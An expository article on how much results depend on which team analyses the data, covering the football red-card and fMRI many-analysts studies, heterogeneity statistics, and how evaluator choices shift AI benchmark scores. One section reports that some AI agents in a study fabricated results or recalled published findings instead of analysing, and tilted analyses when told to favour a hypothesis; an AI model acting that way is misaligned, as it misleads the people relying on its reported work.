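# Many-analysts and multi-site replication studies as measures of disagreement between teams, and what they imply for AI evaluation

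## How disagreement between teams is measured

In a many-analysts study, independent teams receive the same data and question, and each team chooses its own analysis. In a multi-site replication, many laboratories run the same protocol, each on new participants. Both designs measure how much a result depends on who produced it, which a single study by one team cannot show. Psychologists ran many of the early examples in the 2010s, and researchers in neuroscience, sociology, economics and finance have since run many-analysts studies. A similar problem now arises in artificial intelligence, where developers, government institutes and independent testers each choose their own methods for evaluating the same model and sometimes publish different scores.

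### The two designs

In a many-analysts study, the organisers send the same dataset to every team. In the best-known early case, 29 teams received the same football records and were asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams work without contact with each other and decide which records to drop, which variables to include and what statistical model to fit. Their analytic freedom is the set of defensible choices that the question and instructions leave open.

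A multi-site replication removes most of the teams' freedom to choose their own methods. The organisers write one protocol, usually including the analysis, and each laboratory recruits its own participants and follows it, as in psychology's Many Labs projects. Results still differ because chance gives each laboratory a different sample, and perhaps because the effect itself is stronger in some places than in others.

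In a multiverse analysis, one team lists the defensible options at each decision, runs every combination and reports the whole distribution of results. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) discusses one by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski on technology use and well-being among adolescents, which contained 20,776 analyses with standardised coefficients from −0.266 to 0.165. A multiverse can include only the options its team thought of, and it gives an option that hardly any analyst would pick the same weight as a popular one. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes a many-analysts study as a weighted multiverse, in which each analysis counts as often as analysts choose it.

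| Design | Data | Protocol for collecting data | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-analysts study | Same for every team | Same (collection is already over) | Each team chooses its own |
| Multi-site replication | New participants at each site | Same at every site | Same at every site |
| Multiverse analysis | Same throughout | Same (collection is already over) | One team runs every defensible combination |

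None of these varies the experiment itself. To measure how much disagreement comes from experimental design, researchers have to draw participants from one population, assign them at random to different experiments that test the same hypothesis, and analyse all the experiments in the same way. Holzmeister and colleagues found only two studies that had done this. The gap matters for AI because an organisation that creates its own tasks to test a model varies the design as well as the analysis.

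### What the teams are estimating

Organisers can only compare teams whose results are on the same scale. One common measure of the size of an effect, the odds ratio, compares the odds of an event in two groups, and a value of 1 means no difference. Another, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, so d = 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, collected 504 reanalyses of 100 published studies and converted the results to Cohen's d where they could. They warn that the conversion relies on assumptions that may not hold for every analysis.

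Besides numerical estimates, teams also reach verdicts, which are yes-or-no conclusions. Counting verdicts is a crude way to measure disagreement because verdicts can differ even when the estimates are nearly the same. For example, if two teams report estimates of 0.19 and 0.20, each with a standard error of 0.10, only the second is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Teams may also differ in their estimand, the exact quantity they are trying to estimate, whatever method they use. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, don't use the word, but they separate a broad question, Q, from a mathematically precise version, Q*, that the data can answer. Suppose Q is whether doctors should use a certain treatment for a certain disease. One Q* is whether patients who received the treatment had lower one-year mortality in a hospital's records. Another is the treatment's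 causal effect on mortality, taking into account demographics, intensive care and the severity of the disease. If doctors mostly gave the treatment to their sickest patients, the correct answer to the first question could make it look harmful, while the correct answer to the second could make it look helpful.

Kummerfeld and Jones argue that much of the spread in many-analysts studies comes from teams that answer different versions of a vague question. Their main counterexample is a study by van Dongen and colleagues with clear questions and simple data, where the teams used widely different statistical approaches and still reached similar conclusions. Those teams also included internationally known experts, so the clear questions may not be the only reason their conclusions were similar. But the objection applies to every measure of spread, because no formula can distinguish teams that disagree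 about the answer from teams that answered different questions.

### Taking out the part due to chance

Sampling error is variation in a result that arises because a different sample would have given a different number. The standard error is its typical size. In a multi-site replication no participant appears at two sites, so the sampling errors are independent of one another and variances simply add:

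observed variance across sites = τ² + sampling variance

Here τ (tau) is the between-team standard deviation, the spread of results across teams that sampling error does not explain. The formula is part of the random-effects model, in which the sites' true effects vary with standard deviation τ and each site's estimate is its true effect plus sampling error. If τ is zero, all the sites share one true effect and their estimates differ only by chance. Because τ is in the same units as the effect, a reader can compare it directly with the average result.

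A second measure, I², is the share of observed variation across sites that is not due to sampling error:

I² = τ² / (τ² + sampling variance)

I² measures disagreement between studies relative to sampling error, so it rises as the studies become more precise. Researchers often misread it as the amount of real disagreement. Julian Higgins, who introduced the index with a colleague in 2002, has repeatedly corrected this mistake, including in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* (Higgins and López-López, 2025). Suppose τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, is 0.05. With a standard error of 0.10 at every site, I² is 20%. Recruiting enough people to halve the standard error raises I² to 50%, and halving it again raises I² to 80%, even though the true effects are as far apart as before.

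The index also depends on how its two variances are estimated. Higgins and López-López obtained values from 47.4% to 94.2% for the same 13 trials of the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis by changing the estimators. Holzmeister and colleagues prefer a rescaled version, H, the square root of 1/(1 − I²), so an I² of 75% corresponds to an H of 2. H is the factor by which a single study's standard error must be multiplied to allow for the differences between studies.

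### Five teams, read two ways

Suppose five teams report effects of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40, each with a standard error of 0.10. The average is 0.25. The squared distances from the average add up to 0.05, and dividing by four (one less than the number of teams) gives a variance of 0.0125. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 0.112. Its interpretation depends on where the data came from.

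If each team recruited new participants, the sampling variance is 0.10², or 0.01. Subtracting it from the observed variance of 0.0125 leaves τ² = 0.0025, so τ is 0.05 and I² is 20%. The highest result is four times the lowest, but that ratio greatly overstates the disagreement, because chance would produce four fifths of the observed variance. With only five sites, the estimate of τ is also imprecise, and a standard 95% interval for it (by the Q-profile method) runs from 0 to about 0.3.

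If all five teams analysed the same data, the spread of their estimates is called the "nonstandard error". Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *Nonstandard Errors*, by analogy with the standard error. The error is "nonstandard" because it comes from the lack of a standard approach, and it would be zero if every researcher agreed on one way to do the analysis. For the five teams it is 0.112 as a standard deviation. Menkveld and colleagues use the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and the 75th percentile, which here runs from 0.20 to 0.30 and gives 0.10. For a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the interquartile range is 1.35 times the standard deviation, so nonstandard errors from different papers may need converting before they are compared.

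They made this choice because one extreme answer can greatly inflate the standard deviation. In their study of 164 finance teams, one team estimated a yearly change of −6,275,383%. The standard deviation for that question was 490,024% with that answer included and 245% without it.

Attributing the whole 0.112 to the analysts' choices slightly overstates their effect, even though all the analysts had the same sample. Menkveld and colleagues write each estimate as a value specific to the researcher plus a sampling error, and they expect the errors to be correlated across researchers but not identical. For example, one analyst might estimate the centre of a normally distributed population with the mean and another with the median. They have the same estimand and would agree with unlimited data, but when both use the same finite sample, sampling error will make their estimates differ, typically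 by about three quarters of the mean's standard error.

A small extension of the formula covers both readings. If all the sampling errors are equally large and every pair of teams has the same correlation ρ (rho) between its errors, then on average

observed variance across teams = τ² + (1 − ρ) × sampling variance

When each site collects new data, ρ is 0 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If ρ is 1, sampling error shifts every team's estimate equally, the last term vanishes, and analytic choices account for the full 0.112. At ρ = 0.5, τ for the five teams would be about 0.087. Organisers seldom know ρ. Measuring it would require every team to rerun its analysis on many fresh draws of the data, which Menkveld and colleagues call infeasible.

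Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. Bartoš and colleagues think an ordinary random-effects calculation may still give a valid τ for a many-analysts study. Holzmeister and colleagues say the result will be too low, because the calculation subtracts sampling variance as if the errors were independent. By the formula above, Holzmeister and colleagues are right. For the five teams, subtracting the full sampling variance of 0.01 gives a τ of 0.05, but if the errors are highly correlated, the true value is near 0.11. Holzmeister and colleagues also describe an experiment that avoids this problem by giving each analyst a separate random part of the dataset, which makes the errors independent. As of 2024, they knew of no one who had run it.

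Five laboratories with new participants provide five samples' worth of information, so the standard error of their combined estimate falls to 0.05. Five analysts of one dataset add no participants, so their combined standard error should never drop below that of a single analysis, about 0.10. Bartoš and colleagues pooled 1,667 of the analyses of technology use and well-being in the ordinary way, which treats each analysis as having its own data. The 95% interval ran from −0.011 to −0.009, apparently overwhelming evidence of a tiny harm. When they counted the data only once, the interval ran from −0.03 to 0.01, which includes zero.

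### Ranges and standard deviations

The simplest measure of disagreement is the range, the highest estimate minus the lowest. It is a poor way to compare studies with different numbers of teams, because an extra team can widen the range but never narrow it. If estimates are normally distributed, the expected range is about 2.3 standard deviations with five teams, 3.9 with 25 and 5.0 with 100. A study with 100 teams will therefore tend to show more than twice the range of a study with five, even if the standard deviation is the same in both.

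The standard deviation has almost none of this built-in growth. On average, it comes out about 6% too low with five teams and about 1% too low with 25. It is still imprecise with few teams, and one extreme answer can badly distort it, so a careful analyst also checks the interquartile range or repeats the calculation without the outlier. No statistic can fix a further limitation of small groups, which is that they may not capture the full variability of possible results. Aczel and colleagues had only five independent analyses for most of their datasets, and they say they do not know how much of that variability these capture.

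### The choices open to an AI evaluator

Organisations usually evaluate an AI model by giving it a score, such as the percentage of tasks it completes correctly. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) treats this score as the output of a chain of steps, from the choice of questions through the prompt, the settings for generating answers and the marking, to the final averaging. An evaluator can vary any of these steps, and few shared rules constrain the choices. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in its 2026 notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge".

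Evaluators first decide how to word the prompt, whether to include worked examples and what form the answer should take. They also choose sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness a language model uses when generating text. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared four popular software libraries for running tests. Their default temperatures included 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0, and the same model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, depending on the configuration. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) notes that several OpenAI reasoning models support only a temperature of 1, so evaluators cannot choose the temperature for those models.

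A model that has to act as well as answer needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it prompts and tools and runs it in a loop. A scaffold for programming tasks might pass the model a bug report, run the command it writes, return the output and repeat until the model stops or the budget runs out. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* ranks the scaffold as the largest single influence on overall performance. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The available computing resources also affect scores. When Anthropic ran one of its Claude models through the same tasks with the same software under six different resource limits, the success rate rose as the limits loosened.

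Evaluators must also choose the number of attempts, and this choice can change the estimand. If a model solves a task 40% of the time and its attempts are independent, an evaluator who averages over five attempts will report about 40%, while one who gives credit for any success in five will report about 92%. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Evaluators can also take a majority vote over several answers, which Epoch AI points out developers could use to inflate their scores on GPQA.

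Finally, the evaluator chooses how to score the answers. A program can check them against a key, people can mark them, or another language model, called an LLM judge, can grade them. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), for example, the judge receives the question, the response and any reference answer, and returns a single number for correctness, completeness and overall quality. Using a judge means choosing a second model and a second prompt. The evaluator also has to decide how to score refusals. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* counts them as wrong on questions that have an objectively correct answer.

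Evaluators can score even a multiple-choice test in different ways, by reading the answer the model writes or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the options. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports four scoring set-ups for one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Three gave results within two percentage points of each other, including one of 75.80%. The fourth gave 21.10%, worse than guessing among four options. It looked for the answer letter at the very start of the response, where the prompt format did not reliably put it.

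That last result is a malfunction, so counting it as disagreement between defensible methods would be misleading. The same goes for the most dramatic figure from Berriche and colleagues, a gain of 85.9 points for one model after they repaired a test that cut off the model's output at the first line break. Choices that a competent evaluator might really make tend to have smaller effects, though a few have large ones. In the same audit, switching between probabilities and written answers moved the median affected model's score by 2.8 points and the worst-affected model's by 40.9.

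An AI model's score also varies when the same team repeats the same test with the same settings. Because of this run-to-run noise, two organisations that each run a test once can get different scores even with identical methods. Setting the temperature to 0 does not reliably remove the noise. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) explains that the output of a model on a provider's servers can still vary, because the servers process requests in batches and, in some models, route them through different parts of the network. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and reports the average, which cuts the noise to a quarter of its size in a single run.

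## Twenty-nine teams and one question about red cards in football

The 29 teams in the football study tested whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. A red card sends the player off and leaves his team one short for the rest of the match. Referees often have to judge whether a foul deserves one, which leaves room for prejudice. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) reported estimates ranging from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to nearly triple the odds. Critics have since argued that much of this spread came from an unclear question and a few poor analyses.

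### The data and the rounds of feedback

A sports statistics company supplied the records, which covered 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in the 2012–13 season, and the 3,147 referees those men had met in their professional careers up to June 2014. Each of the 146,028 rows described one pairing of a player with a referee, including how many matches they had shared and how many red cards the referee had given the player. Two raters who did not know the research question scored the skin tone of the 1,586 players for whom the company had photographs. The organisers rescaled the scores to run from 0 (very light) to 1 (very dark).

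An odds ratio in this study therefore compares the two ends of the skin-tone scale. Players get a red card in about one of every 230 appearances. If very light-skinned players get one in 0.40% of their matches, an odds ratio of 1.31 implies 0.52% for very dark-skinned players, or about one extra red card per 800 matches.

The records had a flaw that mattered later. The card counts covered players' whole careers, but the records listed only the club and league each player was in when the company collected the data. A player who got all his red cards in Spain and then moved to England would be listed as playing in England.

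The organisers recruited analysts through Twitter, blogs and word of mouth. Of the 33 teams that submitted a first analysis, 29 finished. Those 29 teams had 61 analysts, from bachelor's students to full professors, 38 of whom had a PhD.

Each team first worked alone. The organisers then circulated everyone's methods without the results, and each team received comments from an average of about five others before it submitted a revised analysis. Silberzahn and colleagues expected this feedback to bring the teams closer together, if it had any effect. The teams saw one another's results only after the second round, and then argued about them by email.

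During that argument the leader of Team 10 noticed that some teams may have found no significant effect because they had controlled for club and league. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to rerun their models without them, but let each team decide which version to keep. One co-author, D. Molden, strongly disagreed with that decision. He argued that using a single year's club for a whole career is a mistake and not a defensible choice, because so many players change clubs each year. In a last round, analysts who knew a given technique checked how well other teams had used it, looking for seven possible statistical problems.

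### What the teams reported

The lowest odds ratio was 0.89, the highest was 2.93 and the median was 1.31. In 20 teams' analyses the effect was positive and statistically significant, while the other nine teams found no significant effect. Every team accounted for the number of matches. Apart from this, the teams used 21 different combinations of covariates (variables an analyst adds to a model to hold them constant). Only the player's position appeared in more than half of the analyses, and three teams used none.

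The top of the range depends on two teams, as the third-highest estimate was only 1.71. Team 27 reported 2.93, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.11 to 78.66, which is compatible with almost any answer. Team 21's estimate was equivalent to 2.88, with an interval from 1.03 to 11.47. The team had reported a coefficient of 0.28, which the organisers converted to an odds ratio by treating it as a correlation, so the 2.88 is partly a result of the conversion.

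The middle 15 teams all fell between 1.21 and 1.39. Without Teams 21 and 27, the standard deviation of the estimates drops from 0.45 to about 0.18. The nonstandard error, measured as an interquartile range, is also 0.18, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.13 if the estimates are normally distributed. The teams at the median had a standard error of about 0.12. Among ordinary analyses, the choice of analyst therefore added roughly as much uncertainty as chance did. That is far less than the headline range suggests. Still, one team's confidence interval leaves out about half of the total variance.

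The 20-to-nine split in verdicts is an even worse guide to how much the teams disagreed. Teams 6 and 30 both estimated an odds ratio of 1.28, but Team 6's interval ran from 0.77 to 2.13 and Team 30's from 1.04 to 1.57, so only Team 30 counts as having found an effect. The nine teams that did not find one include Team 27, which had the largest estimate. Team 10 estimated only 1.03 but is among the 20 that did, because its interval ran from 1.01 to 1.05. Twenty-seven of the 29 estimates were above 1, and much of the disagreement over verdicts came from how the teams calculated their uncertainty. Some of those calculations must be wrong. Team 4's interval, for example, ran from 1.20 to 1.21, which is implausibly narrow for such a rare event.

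### Beliefs, expertise and rated quality

To check whether analysts found what they expected to find, the organisers asked each team leader at four points during the project how likely it was that referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Answers given before the teams had the data were only weakly related to their final odds ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.14. For answers given when the teams submitted their final analyses, the correlation was 0.43. Silberzahn and colleagues conclude that the analysts mostly adjusted their beliefs to their results, rather than the reverse. With so few teams, though, the 95% interval for the initial correlation ran from −0.25 to 0.49, so a moderate influence of prior belief remains possible.

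Expertise did not explain much of the disagreement either. The nine teams with the most statistical experience had a median odds ratio of 1.39, and 78% of them found a significant effect, compared with 1.30 and 68% for the rest. But the experienced teams disagreed among themselves as much as the others did.

The evidence is mixed on whether differences in quality explain the differences in results. Silberzahn and colleagues found almost the same median and a similar spread whether or not a team's peers had rated its plan highly. The later expert ratings were also unrelated to the size of the odds ratio. Kummerfeld and Jones reached a different conclusion when they sorted the same 29 teams by their peers' confidence in them. The standard deviation of the odds ratios was 0.01 among teams with a score of 5 and 0.51 among teams with a score of 3 or less.

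Part of the conflict comes from the choice of statistics. A correlation between quality and the odds ratio can show whether better analyses give higher estimates, but not whether they give more similar ones. To measure spread, Silberzahn and colleagues used the median absolute deviation, which a couple of extreme estimates hardly affect, while Kummerfeld and Jones used the more sensitive standard deviation. Their low-confidence group must contain Team 27, because they report a standard deviation of 21.41 for its upper confidence limits, which would be impossible without Team 27's limit of 78.66. The reviewers could evidently spot an analysis that had gone badly wrong, but it is less clear that their ratings separate good analyses from ordinary ones.

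### Was the question clear?

Silberzahn and colleagues found the variation striking precisely because they considered the question clear. In 2021, two sociologists at LMU Munich argued that it was not, and that the teams had read it in at least four ways:

- Some teams took it literally. They wanted to know whether darker-skinned players get more red cards, for whatever reason, and a simple comparison without covariates answers that.
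- Most teams took it as a question about discrimination. They wanted to know whether referees treat players differently because of skin tone alone, so they had to hold constant other things that affect red cards, such as playing in defence.
- Some looked for the model that best predicted red cards and checked whether skin tone was among the predictors. That approach can let in misleading variables, such as goals scored, which a red card itself reduces by sending the player off.
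- Others explored the data with unorthodox methods, apparently because they knew that a crowd of other teams was already covering the standard ones.

If the sociologists are right, the teams had different estimands (different quantities to estimate), and their results could differ without any real disagreement.

The teams' published emails support this. Kummerfeld and Jones quote one team that assumed the question was about skin tone with everything else equal. Another team refused to add the player's position even after reviewers suggested it. Its members reasoned that the data could not support causal claims, and that for a purely descriptive statement it "does not matter why a player ends up getting more red cards".

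Kummerfeld and Jones name three pitfalls that they believe explain most of the variation in many-analysts studies: a vague overall question, the failure to state a precise version that the data can answer, and a team without the necessary expertise. They illustrate the second pitfall with two papers on the same genetic data. According to one title, mouse models "greatly mimic" human inflammatory diseases, and according to the other they "poorly mimic" them. One group had analysed only a subset of the variables, so the papers answered different questions.

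### How far a fixed question narrows the spread

Most teams had never stated which question they were answering, so the Munich sociologists could not group them by question and compare them. They chose to read the question as one about discrimination and ran a multiverse analysis of 486 logistic regressions, covering every combination of several ways to handle age, height, weight, position, club or country, and the share of matches won. All 486 odds ratios were above 1. The sociologists also looked separately at ten of the original teams that they were certain had asked about discrimination.

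| Set of estimates | Median odds ratio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 teams | 1.31 | 0.45 |
| 27 teams, without Teams 21 and 27 | 1.31 | 0.18 |
| Ten teams that clearly asked about discrimination | 1.33 | 0.10 |
| 486 models run by the Munich sociologists | 1.28 | 0.06 |

The drop from 0.45 to 0.06 exaggerates the effect of a clear question. Most of it comes from removing two teams. The multiverse also held much more than the question constant, since the same two people prepared the data once and used logistic regression throughout. As they acknowledge, it leaves out the coding errors and differences in data preparation that separate real teams. It is fairer to compare the 27 teams with the ten, which lowers the standard deviation from 0.18 to 0.10. Even that may overstate the effect, because teams that stated their question clearly may have been more careful in other ways.

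The multiverse also provides evidence against its authors' explanation. Some of the 486 models had no covariates, so they answered the literal question, yet the spread across all the models was still very small. Two of the original teams ran fairly standard regressions without covariates and got 1.38 and 1.39, not far from the overall median. The literal question and the discrimination question are different, but their answers are close in these data. Much of the remaining spread probably came from unusual models, conversions between scales and mistakes.

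Fixing the question also did not increase agreement about statistical significance. Of the 486 models, 68% gave a significant result, almost the same share as among the original teams (69%). The effect is close enough to the significance threshold that small changes in the model can move it to either side. Whether to include club was the most influential choice. Models that included it gave odds ratios about 0.12 lower on average, and club was one of the variables Molden had wanted the teams to drop.

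Even if all 29 teams had agreed, they could all have been wrong, because the data they shared left out factors that might explain the result. The Munich sociologists calculated that a typical result would become statistically insignificant if an unmeasured factor had a correlation of 0.1 with skin tone and about 0.05 with red cards. The data don't include how many minutes each player spent on the pitch or how often he committed fouls, and either could plausibly matter this much. The sociologists think it fairly likely that the apparent discrimination would vanish if analysts could control for such factors.

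In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues already regarded translating a plain question into a statistical model as part of the analysis, and the choices made there as a source of uncertainty. They also thought that asking such a specific question might have made the spread artificially small. In a follow-up project on gender and status in intellectual debates, where teams also chose how to measure the main concepts, some teams reported significant effects in opposite directions. Silberzahn and colleagues considered agreement on the red cards relatively high by comparison. They argued that the best defense against subjectivity in science is to expose it by being open about data and methods.

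Both sides accept that the teams built different statistical models from the same wording of the question. They disagree about whether the spread of results shows uncertainty about the answer or a failure to define the question. The critics have the better case when a researcher is planning a study and can still specify the estimand, but published papers often leave it vague, so Silberzahn and colleagues have the better case for someone reading a finished study. Silberzahn and colleagues also warned against generalising from a single example, and it became clearer whether this one was typical only when Aczel and colleagues organised reanalyses of 100 published studies.

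### AI agents analyse the same data

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) tested whether the vague question explained all of the disagreement, using AI agents in place of people. The agents analysed the football records and two other datasets, one from a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers and one from US election surveys. They were given a specific estimand for each dataset. For football, it was the difference in the probability of a red card between dark- and light-skinned players, after adjustment for other variables. The agents chose the covariates, the model and the treatment of missing data themselves.

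The agents ran on four language models from 2025, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. All used the same scaffold, which gave them a Python session, a command line and a file editor. The researchers set the temperature to 1.0 so that repeated runs would vary, and the run-to-run noise here consists of different analytic choices.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the prompt. In a neutral version, they asked for a rigorous analysis. They described the hypothesis as probably false in a second version and as true in a third. In a fourth, they told the agent to search for the technically defensible specification that most favoured the hypothesis. In the most extreme version, they added, in capitals, that the agent had to maximise the supporting evidence by whatever means.

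In pilot runs, some agents had invented their results, and others had recalled the published football findings from their training data without doing the analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited the full record of each of the 4,946 runs and passed 3,303. It rejected 21–23% of runs with the neutral, sceptical and positive prompts, but more than half of those with the two prompts that asked for favourable evidence. The audit was not fully independent, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the four models doing the analyses.

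Even with the estimand fixed, results from the runs that passed the audit varied widely on all three datasets, and some supported the hypothesis while others did not. In the election data, even the direction of the effect varied. On football, the agents differed in whether they used a linear or a logistic model, how they calculated standard errors and how they handled the rarity of red cards. Agents can therefore disagree when the question is precise. But the spread of their results cannot be compared directly with that of the 29 human teams, because the agents reported differences in probability and the human results are odds ratios. The spread also includes runs whose prompts demanded a favourable answer, so it probably overstates how much agents with neutral instructions would disagree.

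The prompt had a large effect on the verdicts. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most extreme prompt than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the election data, 66 on the programming trial, and an amount in between on football. Telling the agent that the hypothesis was true or false made only a modest difference, which resembles the weak link between prior beliefs and results among the human teams. Most of the shift came from explicit instructions to search for support. The audit reduced the effect of those instructions but did not remove it. On football and the programming trial, different models given the same prompt also often supported the hypothesis at substantially different rates.

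In a further test, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one of the 29 human teams and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents also had to make any choices that the team's report left out. Their estimates clustered around the team's original result, and none of those choices changed the conclusion.

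## Seventy teams analyse one set of brain scans

The organisers of the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study asked narrower questions than the one about red cards. Each of their nine hypotheses specified a region of the brain, a direction of effect and a group of participants. Seventy teams tested all nine on the same scans. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020) reports that an average of one team in five disagreed with the majority on each hypothesis, even though many teams had produced similar maps of brain activity.

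### Nine hypotheses about gambling

The scans came from 108 people who repeatedly chose whether to accept a gamble with an equal chance of winning one amount of money or losing another. For half of the participants, the possible losses were half the size of the possible gains, while for the rest, gains and losses came from the same range. Earlier studies had used both designs and disagreed about whether a possible loss reduces activity in regions that respond to gains, such as the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (behind the forehead), or increases activity in regions linked to negative emotion, such as the amygdala.

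All but one of the teams had already published research using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The organisers gave the teams up to 100 days and told them to analyse the data as they would in their own laboratories, and no two teams followed the same steps. Each team had to answer yes or no to each hypothesis, using its own criteria for a significant result.

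| Hypothesis (group) | Teams answering yes | Forecast by team members | Forecast by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gains raise prefrontal activity (half-size losses) | 37% | 81% | 73% |
| 2. Gains raise prefrontal activity (same range) | 21% | 75% | 73% |
| 3. Gains raise activity in the ventral striatum (half-size losses) | 23% | 74% | 88% |
| 4. Gains raise activity in the ventral striatum (same range) | 33% | 79% | 88% |
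| 5. Losses lower prefrontal activity (half-size losses) | 84% | 95% | 69% |
| 6. Losses lower prefrontal activity (same range) | 33% | 81% | 69% |
| 7. Losses raise amygdala activity (half-size losses) | 6% | 7% | 56% |
| 8. Losses raise amygdala activity (same range) | 6% | 27% | 58% |
| 9. Losses raise amygdala activity more in the same-range group | 6% | 19% | 48% |

On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority on a hypothesis. The share ranged from 6% on the amygdala hypotheses to 37% on hypothesis 1, and the highest possible is 50%, when teams split evenly. Two teams picked at random would give opposite answers about 30% of the time. Each hypothesis also had support from at least four teams, so a researcher who wanted a positive result could have got one by using a method that one of those teams chose.

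### What the prediction markets got wrong

About six weeks after the teams submitted their answers, and before anyone published them, the organisers opened two prediction markets. Eighty-three team members traded in one and 65 other researchers in the other. Each trader received tokens worth $50 to bet on the share of teams that had said yes to each hypothesis, so the final prices are collective forecasts of those shares.

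Both markets greatly overestimated how many teams had said yes. On average 28% of teams had, but the team members' prices implied 60% and the outsiders' 69%. The team members did rank the hypotheses almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.96. They mostly bet in line with their own team's results, which helped them judge which hypotheses were doing well but evidently not how often other teams would say no. The outsiders' rank correlation was 0.55, which could be chance with only nine hypotheses. The trading page also described hypotheses 7 and 8 wrongly for the first four days, which may have distorted some prices.

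Even before the markets opened, the teams had misjudged how typical their results were. Each team rated, from 1 to 10, how similar it expected its result to be to the others'. The median rating was 7 for hypothesis 1, on which the teams disagreed most, and only 8 for hypotheses 7 and 8, on which 94% of them agreed.

### From a scan to a verdict

An fMRI analysis takes many steps, and a team can make different choices at each one:

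1. The team corrects for head movement and fits each person's brain to a common template.
2. It smooths the images by averaging each voxel (a cube of brain a few millimetres wide) with its neighbours. Smoothing suppresses noise but blurs small regions into their surroundings.
3. In each voxel, it estimates how strongly activity rises or falls with the amount at stake. It combines the participants and divides the estimate by its standard error to get a z-statistic. The z-statistics for all the voxels form the unthresholded map.
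4. It corrects for multiple tests. The maps in this study had more than 110,000 voxels, so about 5,500 would pass the usual 5% test by chance alone. The team therefore sets a higher cut-off, or accepts only clusters of neighbouring voxels that pass together.
5. It decides whether any surviving voxels lie in the region that the hypothesis names. Brain atlases outline the amygdala, but the ventromedial prefrontal cortex has no standard anatomical definition.

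Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues looked for features of the analyses that predicted a yes. The clearest predictor was the smoothness of a team's final map, and teams with smoother maps answered yes more often. The amount of smoothing teams deliberately applied did not predict their answers, so other steps, such as the modelling of head movement, probably mattered too. The odds of a yes were nearly seven times as high for teams that used the software package FSL as for teams that used another package, SPM, but this result was not consistent when the researchers resampled the teams.

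In *Isolating the sources of pipeline‐variability in group‐level task‐fMRI results*, Bowring, Nichols and Maumet (2021) made a more controlled comparison by running three other datasets through the main software packages and switching packages at one stage at a time. A few stages caused most of the differences, but the most influential was the model of the brain's response in one dataset, the model of the noise in another and the group-level analysis in the third. Standardising only one of these stages would therefore remove the largest source of differences in some studies but not in others.

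Software versions and processors seem to matter much less. In *Controlling Variability in Neuroimaging Analysis Pipelines with Software Product Lines*, Le Bartz Lyan, Temple and colleagues (2026) reran three of the 70 teams' analyses with different software versions and processors, and the values in the maps changed by 0.01 at most. All three analyses used SPM, and other packages may be less stable. As of late 2025, researchers had reproduced only a limited number of the 70 analyses, largely because the teams' descriptions left out too much detail.

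### Similar maps, opposite verdicts

Sixty-four teams submitted usable unthresholded maps. The average rank correlation between two teams' maps was about 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the hypothesis. But for each hypothesis, 31 to 50 teams formed a cluster whose maps were more alike, with average correlations of 0.44 to 0.85. For hypothesis 1, the cluster had 50 teams and an average correlation of 0.67, yet 38% of those teams said yes to the hypothesis and 62% said no.

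Some of the low correlations came from mistakes. On hypotheses 1 and 3, seven teams' maps were negatively correlated with the main cluster's. Four of those teams had estimated the wrong quantity because they had not properly separated the effect of the size of the gain from the brain's overall response to the task.

A rank correlation compares patterns and ignores magnitude, so it is 1 even if every value in one team's map is 1.5 times the value in another's. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the variation was of this kind, with effects in the same regions and directions but of different strengths. They think the usual practice of hiding everything below the cut-off in published brain images made the teams look far more inconsistent than they were. Thomas Nichols, a lead author of the original study, co-wrote this critique.

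As with any significance test, a small difference in strength can produce opposite verdicts. With a cut-off of 3.1, a team with a z-statistic of 3.2 says yes and a team with 3.0 says no. If the first team had chosen a cut-off of 3.3, it would also have said no, even though its map would be the same.

How often this happens depends on how close the estimates are to the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 3.1 and many teams' z-statistics are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. If their average is 3.1, half of the teams will say yes. If it is 4.1, about 98% will, even though the estimates are just as spread out. Researchers must therefore measure agreement on estimates separately from agreement on verdicts, and the same applies to AI tests with a pass mark.

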